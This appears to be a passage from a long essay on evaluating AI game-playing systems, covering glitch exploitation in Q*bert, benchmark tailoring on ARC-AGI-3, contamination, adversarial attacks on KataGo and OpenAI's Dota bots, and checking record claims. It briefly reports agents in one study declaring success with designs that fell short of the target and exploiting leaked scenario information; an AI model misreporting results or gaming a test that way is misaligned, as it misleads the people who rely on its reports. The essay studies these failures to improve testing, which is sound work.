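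The argument is weaker when the player found the glitch by luck. The Q\*bert network came from a process that tried 798 random variations per round and kept whatever scored well. That process can preserve a lucky accident without any understanding of why it worked, and the finished network could not repeat the trick reliably. Even a deliberate discovery can leave the intended ability untested. A player who uses a glitch to jump from the first level to the credits may understand the software very well, but hasn't shown that they can play the second level.

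It therefore helps to know how the player found the glitch and to test whether it can repeat the trick from different starting positions. A tester also needs to know how much of the original task the player still had to do. Seekers that surfed on boxes still had to find the hiders, but once the platforms in Q\*bert started blinking, the player only had to keep hopping.

### Set the rule first and report both scores

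Testers should state which behaviour counts before they see any results. Otherwise they may be tempted to call a trick clever when a favoured system uses it and a glitch when a rival does. For a test of planning, the rule might be:

> Any move through the normal controls counts. We score runs separately if the player skips a level, gets information from outside the game, or earns points after the game stops advancing.

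No list will cover every trick, so the rule should also specify who decides new cases. Their decisions should apply to every system, including those already tested. As with speedruns, an older result can move to another category without being deleted.

The next step is to report the score with and without the disputed behaviour. For network 1 in Q\*bert, a report could give the average score, 263,242, add that the bug produced most of the points in eight of the 30 games, and give the average for the other 22. Leaving out the eight games is only a rough correction, because we don't know how the network would have done in them without the bug. Fixing the fault and rerunning the test, as Chen and colleagues did, is better. A limit on the score, like the one in ARC-AGI-3, reduces the effect of a glitch but doesn't show that one occurred.

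Someone has to watch the replays to separate the scores that relied on a glitch from those that didn't. Chrabaszcz and colleagues identified both Q\*bert tricks by looking at the play. The best replays to watch first are those with the highest scores, the longest games and any result that should be impossible. A random sample is a useful addition, but a small one can miss a glitch. If a glitch occurs in eight of 30 games, five randomly chosen replays have an 18% chance of missing it, and ten have a 2% chance.

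When an agent uses tools, testers also need to read the record of what it did outside the game. Chen and colleagues discovered their leak because some agents' reports contained a suspicious amount of information about the scenarios. But the reports can't replace the other records, because in 39 sessions an agent declared success with a design that fell clearly short of the target. One such design had a survival rate of 50.1% when it needed 75%.

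## Test whether play was tailored to the benchmark

A high score can come from preparing for one particular game, and a small change to that game may then be enough to ruin the score. Players of the 1980 arcade game Pac-Man prepared this way. The player steers through a maze eating dots while four ghosts chase, and the ghosts respond to the same moves in the same way every time. Frightened ghosts seem to turn at random, but the game's random-number generator restarts from the same value at the start of every level and every life. Anyone who repeats a route exactly therefore meets the ghosts in the same places.

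Players worked out safe routes, called *patterns*, and memorised them. The game stops getting harder at level 21, so players could use one pattern to clear every level from then through level 255. Running a pattern takes a good memory and precise timing, but it is weak evidence that the player can escape the ghosts in an unfamiliar position.

In the sequel, Ms. Pac-Man, some ghosts move randomly for the first few seconds of each level, so fixed routes no longer work reliably and players have to watch the ghosts and react to them.

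### Sticky actions on Atari

AI researchers encountered the same problem with the Atari 2600, which has no built-in source of randomness. If a game starts in the same state and receives the same joystick actions at the same moments, it always plays out the same way. A program can therefore get a high score without looking at the screen.

Machado and colleagues, whose *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* appeared in a journal in 2018, tested a program called the Brute that does this. It tries out sequences of actions, remembers which ones scored well, and repeats them. They then switched on *sticky actions*, a setting that gives the emulator a 0.25 probability, at each step, of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If a memorised route has *k* changes of action, the chance that all of them happen on time is

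P = 0.75ᵏ

For a route with 20 changes, that is about 0.3%. The Brute's scores fell sharply, for example from about 6,900 points to about 300 in Asterix. DQN, which chooses its actions based on the screen image, lost far less.

Sticky actions disrupt memorised timing, but a program can still memorise the levels. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate new levels automatically, so that researchers can train a program on some levels and test it on others. Programs trained on a few levels did well on those and much worse on new ones. In some games, they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap.

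Those programs were trained from scratch. Language models are trained on text about many games before they play one, so the Procgen figures are a poor guide to how well today's models play new levels. Comparing results on known and new levels is still useful.

### Known games and known types of game

*ARC-AGI-3* separates two kinds of tailoring, which it calls task-specific and domain-specific overfitting. In the first, *tailoring to known games*, a system is scored on public games that it trained on or that its harness designer had seen. In the second, *tailoring to the type of game*, developers prepare the system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for example by training it on thousands of computer-generated imitations or giving it a harness with strategies that suit these puzzles.

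The replay program that scores 100% on the public games is an extreme case of tailoring to known games. It works because ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic, which is also why Pac-Man patterns work. It would have no moves to replay on a new game.

Play can be tailored to a type of game, as one entry in the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition shows. According to ARC Prize, the entry by a competitor called Reki, which was in second place at the end of June, has a built-in preference for clicking small, button-like shapes in rare colours. That rule doesn't depend on any particular game, so it could help on private games too. But it comes from a person's insight into how such puzzles tend to work, and it would be useless in a text adventure.

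Private games are therefore a good test of whether play was tailored to known games, but a weaker test of whether it was tailored to this type of game. The foundation tries to strengthen the test by giving the private games mechanics that overlap little with those of the public ones. Both sets still share the coloured grid, the small set of controls and the lack of instructions.

### A harness that worked on one game and not another

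Before the launch, the foundation had researchers build harnesses using only three public games: ls20, ft09 and vc33. A team at Duke University built one that let the model write Python code to search the record of its earlier moves. With it, the model solved all three games in about as many actions as people needed.

The foundation then tried the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of a game called tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with Duke's. On bp35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as clear evidence that success with such harnesses on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

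The two results don't support that conclusion very well. The researchers did not build the harness on tr87, so the 97.1% shows it succeeding on an unfamiliar game. The failure on bp35 shows that it didn't work everywhere, but bp35 is also hard for people. Only 2 of 14 testers finished it, while ARC Prize reports that 6 of 12 finished tr87. The harness's average gain on all 22 games that its designers had not seen would be a better estimate of how well it carries over to new games.

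The tr87 result is stronger evidence for another point in the paper. The same model went from 0.0% to 97.1%, so it must have been able to read the grid and send valid moves all along.

### Near-perfect scores on the public games

By the summer of 2026, several teams had reached or approached 100% on the public set. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, describe a harness that has the model write down its theory of the game as a program:

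1. **Predict.** The model writes code that predicts what each action will do to the screen.
2. **Check.** The harness runs the code on every move made so far and lists the wrong predictions, which the model uses to correct its theory.
3. **Plan.** The model searches for a winning sequence inside its own program, which uses up no actions in the real game.
4. **Act.** The harness carries out the plan one move at a time and stops at the first surprise.

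With Schema, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the public games and finished all 183 levels with 57% of the actions in the human baseline. It scored 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's general harness for programming, and about 20% in the official harness.

NVIDIA reports a score of 100% for AVO (Agentic Variation Operators), a harness with a long-term memory and a supervisor that steps in when the agent gets stuck. With Claude Opus 5, AVO needed 6,624 actions for the 183 levels. VISTA, another harness built for these games, needed 7,542 with the same model. NVIDIA warns that this is not a controlled comparison, because the two harnesses differ in many ways.

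*100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes agents that write a manual for each game as they play. In a *cold* run, the agent starts without a manual. In a *warm* run, it has the manual from its own earlier runs, and in a *seeded* run, it has one written by another model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.15% in its cold run and 100%, 94.81% and 100% in its three warm runs. One warm run scored lower than the cold run, so it isn't clear how much the manuals helped Sol.

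They clearly helped a weaker model. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33% cold and 96.42% with Sol's manuals. The gap formula from the discussion of validity gives

G = 96.42 − 37.33 = 59.09 points

About three-fifths of the seeded score therefore came from the manuals. The score is a fair test of whether a cheap model can use an expensive model's notes, but not of whether it can learn an unfamiliar game. The human baseline it is compared with also comes from people who had no notes.

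Bedi argues that the manuals pass on understanding rather than stored solutions, because Gemini still got stuck on lf52, the game with the most notes. This is weak evidence, since the notes on lf52 may be incomplete while those on other games contain full solutions. Better evidence is that Gemini won one game in 104 actions when Sol had needed 120, partly by crossing a diagonal in 7 clicks instead of 18. To settle the question, someone could rearrange the levels without changing the rules, so that only understanding would help with the new layouts.

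### The private competition

Tufa Labs' winning score in the 2026 contest, the 72.56% that Faisal reports, came from 55 fully private games. It is tempting to subtract this from the 100% on the public set and blame the 27-point difference on tailoring, but much more than the games changed:

| System | Model | Games | Score | Preparation or help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | Claude Fable 5 | 25 public | 99.2% | Harness for discovering a game's rules |
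| AVO | Claude Opus 5 | 25 public | 100% | General agent with an interface partly based on VISTA |
| Bedi's agent, warm | GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 public | 100% | Notes from earlier runs of the same games |
| Tufa Labs | Runs offline | 55 fully private | 72.56% | Entry built for the contest |
| Official Provider Adapter | GPT-6 Astra | 55 semi-private | 99.9% | The provider's general memory features |

The most important difference is probably the model. Winning entries have to run offline, so they can't call Claude or GPT. Tufa Labs' entry was also leading at the end of June, when it used Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model small enough to run locally. Zeng and colleagues include a comparison from DiG-bench in which all models used the same basic harness. Qwen 3.6 27B won 1.4% of the games and Claude Opus 5 won 71.4%. That gap could easily account for 27 points.

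Scores also depend on how teams chose which runs to count. The July version of Schema, with which Sol scored 95.35%, ran every game once at a lower effort setting. Zeng and colleagues then used the highest setting to rerun any game that had scored below 80, and kept the better result. This would raise the average even if the setting stayed the same. A system that is equally likely to score 60 or 90 on a game has a true average of 75, but a second try after every 60 would raise its reported average to 82.5. The later paper gives results for each setting separately, and Sol scored 96.7% at the highest one, so the reruns can't be the main reason for Schema's success.

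Astra's 99.9% is the best evidence that near-perfect scores don't require known games. Astra played unpublished games without a harness designed for ARC-AGI-3, which nearly rules out tailoring to known games as the explanation. There is a small risk that the games leaked, because the foundation has to send these semi-private games to the companies' servers to test their models. Astra's training may still have included many games of the same type.

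The developer of the third-placed entry in June found that tests on the public games did not reliably predict the entry's leaderboard position. An elaborate harness can evidently hurt performance on new games. The same entry got its best score with most of its extra machinery turned off, and Tufa Labs found that hand-crafted tools made its model play worse.

### What the models saw in training

Play can also be tailored to a benchmark without a special harness, if the benchmark's puzzles are in the model's training data. The best-documented case concerns ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the predecessors of ARC-AGI-3. In these static puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. People find them easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the two people who tested the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles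 scored 97% and 98%.

The puzzle files store each colour as a number. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only the numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI or colours. In its reasoning, the model nevertheless called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for them. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, and the usual colour codes for computer terminals don't explain it, since 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan there.

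*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that ARC puzzles were well represented in the model's training data, and suggests how training could raise scores even when the test puzzles stay secret. A company can have a model generate similar puzzles, solve them, and check the answers automatically, then train the model on the reasoning that worked and repeat the process. After millions of puzzles, most of the secret ones would resemble puzzles the model had practised.

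The colour evidence supports only part of this. It shows that the model had seen ARC material, which is unsurprising because the public puzzles have been online for years. It doesn't show that the model had seen any secret puzzles or practised on invented ones, or that its score would have been lower without the exposure. The foundation says that the training may have been incidental. A useful follow-up test would renumber the colours in the secret puzzles and check whether the score falls.

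Training on one type of puzzle can produce a respectable score. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 contest's public leaderboard. A model that small has little general ability to draw on. The previous year's winner scored 24.03% on the private leaderboard, which uses different puzzles, so the two scores are only roughly comparable.

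For ARC-AGI-3, each model's *training cutoff*, the date at which its training data ends, helps to show whether it could have seen the public games. Zeng and colleagues list these dates. The cutoffs for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are in January and February 2026, before the full launch in March, although three of the public games had been online since the 2025 preview contest. GPT-6 Astra's cutoff is in April and Claude Opus 5's is in May, so those two could have seen all the public games and perhaps some of the 342 recordings of human play that the foundation released.

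The models with later cutoffs also score much higher on the semi-private games. Claude Opus 4.8, with a cutoff in January, scored 1.5%, and Opus 5 scored 30.2%. Exposure to the public games may have contributed, but newer models are also better at many other things, and the cutoff dates can't separate the two causes. Companies may also continue to train a model on material newer than its stated cutoff. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) reports a score of about 99% on the public games with Sol, but claims only that the public set is saturated, partly because Sol was released after the games.

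### General methods can come from special harnesses

The foundation objects to special harnesses because their scores partly measure the intelligence of the people who designed them. But *ARC-AGI-3* accepts that a method developed for one benchmark may turn out to be useful everywhere. Its example is chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This began as an outside technique for getting better answers from GPT-3, and OpenAI later developed it internally and built it into its model o1. The foundation expects the best ideas from ARC-AGI-3 harnesses to be built into models in the same way.

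Some evidence suggests that this is happening. The Duke harness helped the model find information in a long record of past moves. The companies' own memory features address a similar problem, and they later brought large gains on games that nobody outside the foundation had seen.

AVO's first task was to speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. Over seven days, it tried more than 500 approaches and produced code up to 10.5% faster than a leading alternative. NVIDIA then connected the same agent to ARC-AGI-3, so AVO's success is unlikely to depend entirely on tricks for puzzle games, though its interface did borrow ideas from VISTA.

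Zeng and colleagues tested Schema on two other benchmarks, using GPT-6 Astra. Both came out after Astra's training cutoff, so the model is unlikely to have seen them:

- **DiG-bench.** On the 21 public text games, Astra won 19 with Schema and 11 with the basic harness at medium effort. At maximum effort, it won 21 and 19.
- **MazeBench.** In this large maze of 256 rooms, Astra had collected 30 gems after 20,673 actions with Schema, against 23 with OpenAI's programming harness, Codex.

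Schema is therefore useful beyond coloured grids. However, its advantage on DiG-bench nearly disappears at maximum effort, and the MazeBench comparison is based on one long run with each harness. Both benchmarks also require the player to discover hidden rules, as ARC-AGI-3 does, so they are a weaker test of generality than AVO's change of task.

The parts of Schema that raise the score are also general. On the ten longest public games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.9% with the full harness, 58.8% when it had to describe the game in prose instead of code, and 52.4% when the harness no longer stopped a plan after a wrong prediction. Checking predictions and stopping when one is wrong make sense in almost any unfamiliar situation.

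Rodionov's results suggest that a strong model may not need such a harness. At the highest effort setting, Sol finished every public level with only the ordinary tools of a programming agent and an instruction to keep a written theory of the game. It took 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Zeng and colleagues found that the same model, at the same setting and running in Codex, won only 15 of the 25 games. Rodionov's agent also runs on Codex, but the prompts and the program that managed the runs were different, and such details apparently still matter a great deal.

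All this is good evidence that some methods developed for ARC-AGI-3 are general. But a public-set score still doesn't measure how well a system handles new games, because a general method and a tailored one can both score 100% on games their designers know.

### Change the game and report the drop

To find out how much of a score depends on tailoring, a tester can change one thing at a time and run the same system again. Each change defeats a different kind of preparation:

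| Change | Preparation that stops working |
|---|---|
| The random seed, or sticky actions | A memorised sequence of moves |
| The layout of the levels | A memorised route or stored solution |
| The colours, or the direction the grid faces | Recognising the game by its appearance |
| A rule of the game | Notes or training on how this game works |
| The whole game | Anything specific to the known games |
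| The format, for example text instead of grids | Strategies that suit only this type of game |

The system should keep its usual harness and settings, but not its notes from the original version unless the claim is about reusing notes. Some drop in performance is normal when a tester changes a rule, because any player needs a few moves to discover the change. The system should therefore be compared with a newcomer to the altered game. If it does worse than the newcomer, it is probably relying on knowledge of the old version.

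New games have to be different enough to count as new. The foundation's designers tested this by asking whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games probably had too much in common. For example, if separate solutions take 100 lines each and a single program for both takes 90, that program is 55% shorter than the 200 lines, so one of the games should be dropped.

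Testers also need to keep some games back until the end, because each round of testing and improvement reveals something about the games. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, but most ARC-AGI-3 games are private. The foundation keeps half of the private games away from the commercial models it tests over the internet.

The result to report is the drop from the known games to the new ones, along with both scores. Part of any drop may simply reflect harder games, which may be why Sol fell from 13.3% on the public games to 7.8% on the semi-private ones even in the plain official harness. A reference system that nobody tailored to the benchmark can help to correct for this:

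extra drop = (tailored known − tailored new) − (reference known − reference new)

Suppose a system with a special harness scores 95% on known games and 60% on new ones, while the reference system scores 70% and 55%. The first system drops 35 points and the reference system drops 15, so the greater difficulty of the new games leaves about 20 points of the first system's drop unexplained. This estimate is rough, and it is unreliable when a score is close to 0% or 100%, because the score has little room to move. Running both systems several times would show whether 20 points is more than their normal variation.

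## Let human opponents try to beat the system

A player can win almost every game and still lose to someone who has found the right trick. *Average strength* is how well a player does against the opponents it usually meets. *Worst-case strength* is how well it does against whichever opponent is best at beating it:

average strength = sum of (share of games against an opponent × win rate against that opponent)

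worst-case strength = lowest win rate against any opponent

Suppose a system plays 1,000 opponents equally often, always beating 999 of them and always losing to the other one. Its average win rate is 99.9%, but its worst-case win rate is 0%. Testing against ordinary opponents measures only the average, because few of them look for weaknesses in that particular system.

Researchers measure worst-case weakness as *exploitability*, which is how much more the best possible opponent gains against a player than against perfect play. Suppose someone plays rock-paper-scissors for one point a round and chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against an opponent who chooses at random, this player breaks even. An opponent who always chooses paper wins 50% of rounds and loses 25%, gaining an average of 0.25 points per round. Perfect play would hold that opponent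 to zero, so the player's exploitability is 0.25.

Nobody can calculate how exploitable a system is in a game as large as Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so testers have to look for an opponent that wins. Finding one sets a minimum for how exploitable the system is, but failing to find one doesn't show that the system is safe.

### The one-on-one Dota 2 bot

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy the main building in each other's base. Each player controls a character called a hero. Towers defend each base, and computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards the enemy's. Some tournaments also include a one-on-one version. In 2017, OpenAI trained a bot to play it through *self-play*, in which a program learns by playing against copies of itself.

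OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists the bot's results against current and former professionals that August:

| Date | Opponent | Bot's wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Blitz | 3–0 |
| 7 August | Pajkatt | 2–1 |
| 7 August | CC&C | 3–0 |
| 9 August | Arteezy | 10–0 |
| 10 August | SumaiL | 6–0 |
| 11 August | Dendi | 2–0 |

SumaiL, a leading one-on-one player, called the bot unbeatable. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), which announced the bot's win over Dendi, described it as undefeated that week against many top professionals, including SumaiL. However, by OpenAI's account, SumaiL also played the previous day's version and went 2–1 against it, so the description fits only the newest version.

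Pajkatt beat OpenAI's bot in a game by buying a magic wand, an item that restores health, unusually early. Pajkatt lured the bot into a fight and then healed. The bot was normally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an early wand. OpenAI then added that item choice to the bot's training.

OpenAI also set up the bot at The International, the tournament where it beat Dendi, and let people try to beat it by any means. According to Upcomer's *OpenAI Five defeat Dota 2 champions OG in showmatch*, the prize was a free item in the game. Over more than 1,000 games, players found three kinds of winning play:

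- **Luring creeps away.** The player attracted the bot's creeps as soon as they appeared and led them around the map. The player repeated this until dozens were following, and the bot's tower eventually fell.
- **Buying speed.** Two cheap items gave the player's hero a large speed advantage at the start. This allowed a quick first kill, and the player then had to use the lead to get a second.
- **Attacking at once.** The player killed the bot at the lowest level by landing three to five spells in quick succession.

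The first is the clearest example of a blind spot. Copies of the bot presumably never led each other's creeps around the map, so self-play gave the bot no reason to learn a response. The third took a lot of skill, but several players rated 6,000 to 7,000 managed it, well below SumaiL's 8,300 and Arteezy's 10,000. OpenAI didn't publish how many games the bot lost at the event, so we can't compare its win rate there with its record against professionals.

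OpenAI also fixed such weaknesses by varying the bot's training games, which already randomised properties such as health, speed and starting level. When one tester kept beating the bot, the developers varied more of the conditions, and the tester began to lose (OpenAI (2018)). OpenAI said that it could fix the three exploits from the tournament much as it had fixed the wand problem, but it had moved on to the five-player game and didn't report fixing them.

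### OpenAI Five and the public Arena

The new system, OpenAI Five, used five copies of one neural network, each controlling a hero. In August 2018 it won two games against a team of mostly former professionals. For the third game, the audience deliberately chose a bad line-up of heroes for OpenAI Five. The system estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before play began, and it lost (OpenAI, 2018). Later that month it lost to two teams of top players, with line-ups that a third party had chosen (OpenAI, *The International 2018*, 2018).

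After much more training, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 on 13 April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the teams could use only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and no items that let a player control several units at once. Two teams can be drawn from 17 heroes in about 4.9 million ways, and from 117 heroes in about 22 quadrillion. The win is good evidence of championship-level play in the restricted game, but opponents had far fewer strange combinations to try than they would have had in the full game.

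OpenAI then opened the system to the public from 18 to 21 April, in an event called the Arena, to find out how far people could exploit it (OpenAI, 2019). After the OG match, Irpan (2019) predicted that somebody would find a "cheese strategy", a simple trick that the bot handled badly.

OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. Twenty-nine teams beat it, in 42 games altogether. But 3,140 of its 7,215 wins were games that the human team abandoned, sometimes right after choosing heroes. Without those games, the win rate is

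4,075 / (4,075 + 42) = 99.0%

The win rate is still extremely high, although the loss rate rises from about 0.6% to 1.0%. Counting abandoned games as wins is reasonable if the teams were losing, but a team that leaves before play begins hasn't tested the system.

The first human victory came after 459 games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. The winners were Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team had 10 of the 42 human wins. The other 28 winning teams shared the remaining 32, so at least 24 of them won only once.

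ONE Esports describes the ten wins as a streak and says the team used the same strategy throughout. Its players spread out along the map's three paths and avoided team fights, which were OpenAI Five's strength. They killed enemy creeps before they could reach the team's base, which made its buildings harder to destroy. They also used invisibility to attack buildings and escape. Once the bots' main building was exposed, the players destroyed it quickly with items bought for that purpose, and the bots were slow to defend it.

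Ten straight wins are very unlikely to be luck, since even a team with a 50% chance in each game would manage them only once in 1,024 attempts. At least 10 of the 42 losses, or 24%, therefore seem to come from one repeatable strategy. How many of the other 32 came from it is less clear. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Vice that teams won by using every weakness, slowly building up resources and never taking a fair fight. This resembles the ten-win strategy, and players were sharing discoveries online, but his description is too general to show that the other teams copied it.

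Brockman also said that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against ordinary game bots. This seems fair, since the winning strategy required five people to coordinate for a whole game. But Irpan's prediction was right in the more important respect, because one team found a way to repeatedly beat a system that defeated almost everyone else.

### An attack on the Go program KataGo

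Go provides better measurements because researchers can play thousands of games against a fixed program. Players take turns placing stones on a board and capture their opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is much stronger than the best human players.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat KataGo. This attacker played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When planning, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, instead of assuming that KataGo would choose the moves the attacker would choose. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

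The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the strict scoring rules used for computer Go. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without *search*, the process of looking ahead before each move. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the training against the patched version of KataGo and found a more serious weakness. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often doesn't drop until one move before the capture.

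This *cyclic attack* won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is more than it needs to beat the best humans. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The attacker is a terrible Go player. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat it in both of their recorded games. Yet the attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals. A rating that puts every player on a single scale can't represent these results, because they form a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

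People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. *Human games*, the team's collection of game records, reports that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based bot that was the strongest available on a popular Go server. Pelrine also captured the ring in the game the bot won, but the bot still had enough points. Pelrine won another game after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a top human almost certain to beat anyone.

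### How well later defences worked

KataGo's developer began adding positions from the attack to its training in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. One alternated between training an attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's neural network, which combines information from small areas of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts more directly.

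Each defence worked well against attacks that already existed and much less well against attackers trained to beat it:

| Defence | Wins for earlier attacks | Wins for a new attack | Positions examined per move against the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions from the attack added to training (December 2023 version) | 0% | 65% | 4,096 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 42% | 65,536 |
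| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% | 65,536 |

The developer then added positions from the newer attacks. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 positions per move. Most of the successful attacks still captured a ring, with changes that people would find minor. One instead got KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 positions per move.

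The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker beat the nine-round defender in 81% of games at 512 positions per move, but in only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power. In the nine-round process, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender, so faster ways to find attacks could lead to better defences.

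*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, called MADRID. It searches for a varied set of game situations in which a system plays badly, rather than training a new opponent. The method is fast and works with many kinds of system. Unlike the Go attacks, though, it does not necessarily show that an opponent could bring about these situations, and a weakness matters less if no opponent can.

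### What a defeat shows

A repeatable defeat refutes the claim that a system has mastered a game against all opponents, but it doesn't show that the system's earlier wins were luck. The one-on-one Dota bot won 27 of its 30 listed games against professionals, even counting SumaiL's 2–1 record against the older version. A player with an even chance in each game would do at least that well about once in 237,000 attempts.

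The 2–0 win over OG is weaker evidence by itself, since a team would beat an equal opponent 2–0 a quarter of the time. But OpenAI Five had won all ten of its other listed games against professional teams since October 2018. If the teams were evenly matched, it would win all twelve games only once in 4,096 attempts, so chance doesn't plausibly explain the wins. The restrictions on heroes still limit what they show about the full game.

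Human experts also lose to unfamiliar tactics. Arteezy was winning a practice game against an OpenAI tester when the tester surprised him with a strategy learned from the bot. Dozens of professionals later trained against the bot, and the commentator Blitz said that players adapted to its fast style. A person who loses to a trick can look for an answer before the next game, as MaNa may have done before beating AlphaStar, but a program that is no longer being trained will keep losing to the same trick.

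It therefore helps to ask whether a person would have made the same mistake. Tseng and colleagues call a system *human robust* if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would avoid. Pajkatt's early wand might have surprised a good human player too, so it is only modest evidence of a strange gap in the bot's ability. KataGo clearly fails the standard, because even beginners can learn to see the ring and avoid the trap. Its games against professionals still show great skill, but not a reliable ability to tell when a group of stones is in danger.

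### How to run the test

Testers who want to measure worst-case strength can combine the best features of these cases:

1. **Freeze the system.** Every challenger should face the same version with the same settings. SumaiL's results against two versions a day apart show how quickly the opponent can change.
2. **Open it to everyone.** Challengers need unlimited practice and access to earlier games, so that they can build on each other's discoveries. Testers should also train programs to attack the system. People had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before.
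3. **Pay for wins that can be repeated.** A prize for a single win rewards people for playing until they get lucky. A better prize goes to anyone who can describe a method and win with it again.
4. **Retest the winners in new games.** If 1,000 teams each play three games with a 10% chance of winning each one, about one team will win all three by luck. Twenty more games would usually expose such a team.
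5. **Report both results.** The average should cover all challengers, with abandoned games listed separately. The worst case should be the system's win rate in the retest against its most successful challenger. If that challenger wins 15 of 20 games, the system's worst known win rate is 25%, and its true worst case may be lower.

The report should also state how much time or computing power the successful attack took, since a weakness that anyone can find in an afternoon is more serious than one that takes months of computing. If the developers fix the weakness, the testers need to reopen the contest to new attacks. KataGo's December 2023 version would have had a perfect record if tested only against the old attack, but a new attacker could beat it in 65% of games.

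## Verify that the record is real

The earlier checks all assume that the reported result happened. To test that assumption, an investigator can work out the best result the game allows, calculate how lucky the player would have had to be, or try to reconstruct the run. People who keep video game records have used all these methods, and each has a counterpart in AI testing.

### Find the best possible result

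One way to find a limit on possible scores is to test an easier version of the game. In Barnstorming, an Atari 2600 game, the player flies a plane past obstacles as quickly as possible. The well-known Atari player Todd Rogers held the record, at 32.04 seconds. *I have reason to believe Todd Rogers was dishonest* reports that members of an internet forum tested this time in July 2002 with an altered copy of the game that had no obstacles. Flying in a straight line still took 32.07 seconds. Nobody can fly the real course faster than an empty one, so Twin Galaxies withdrew the record a week after the discussion began.

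The false time may have been a typing error. Activision, the game's publisher, listed Rogers's time as 32.74 until early 1986, but a letter that July gave it as 32.04. A limit can show that a result is wrong without showing how the mistake happened.

Rogers's most famous record was in Dragster, an Atari drag racing game that he said he had finished in 5.51 seconds in 1982. The target time in the game's manual was 5.74 seconds, and an Activision employee had managed 5.64. Thirty-five years later, nobody else had done better than 5.61.

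Dragster has no obstacles to remove, so the speedrunner Eric Koziel worked out the limit from the game's code. The player controls only the gas and the clutch. In the account that TASVideos published, Koziel explains how the game uses them to move the car:

1. **Engine speed.** Holding the gas raises the engine speed, which can safely reach 31. At 32, the engine blows up and the player is out.
2. **Speed limit.** The engine speed and the gear together set a limit on the car's speed. The limit roughly doubles with each gear.
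3. **Acceleration.** At each step, a car below the limit gains 2 units of speed and a car above it loses 1. Changing gear too early makes the engine slow down.
4. **Distance.** The game adds the car's speed to its distance at each step. The car finishes at 24,832 units.

Koziel put these rules into a spreadsheet, looked for the best moments to change gear, and confirmed the results in an emulator. The best time was 5.57 seconds, with the car 98 units past the finish line.

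The clock advances by about 0.03 seconds per step, so the next faster time is 5.54. A car at its top speed covers 253 units per step. To finish one step earlier, it would therefore have to be 253 units past the line at 5.57:

24,832 + 253 = 25,085 units

The best car has covered only 24,930 units by then, 155 too few. Rogers's time is two steps faster than 5.57, so it would require 25,338 units, 408 more than the best car has covered.

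Koziel had tried the obvious alternatives but not every possible sequence of gear changes. A speedrunner called MrWint also worried that the spreadsheet might not allow everything the game does, and independently took the game's code apart. In an account also on TASVideos, MrWint reported that the game doesn't reset the engine speed between races, so a player can start with values that Koziel's spreadsheet excluded. MrWint wrote a program to search for the best play from every starting value, and the limit was still 5.57. *Dragster*, a separate online analysis, used another search method and found the same maximum distance, 24,930 units.

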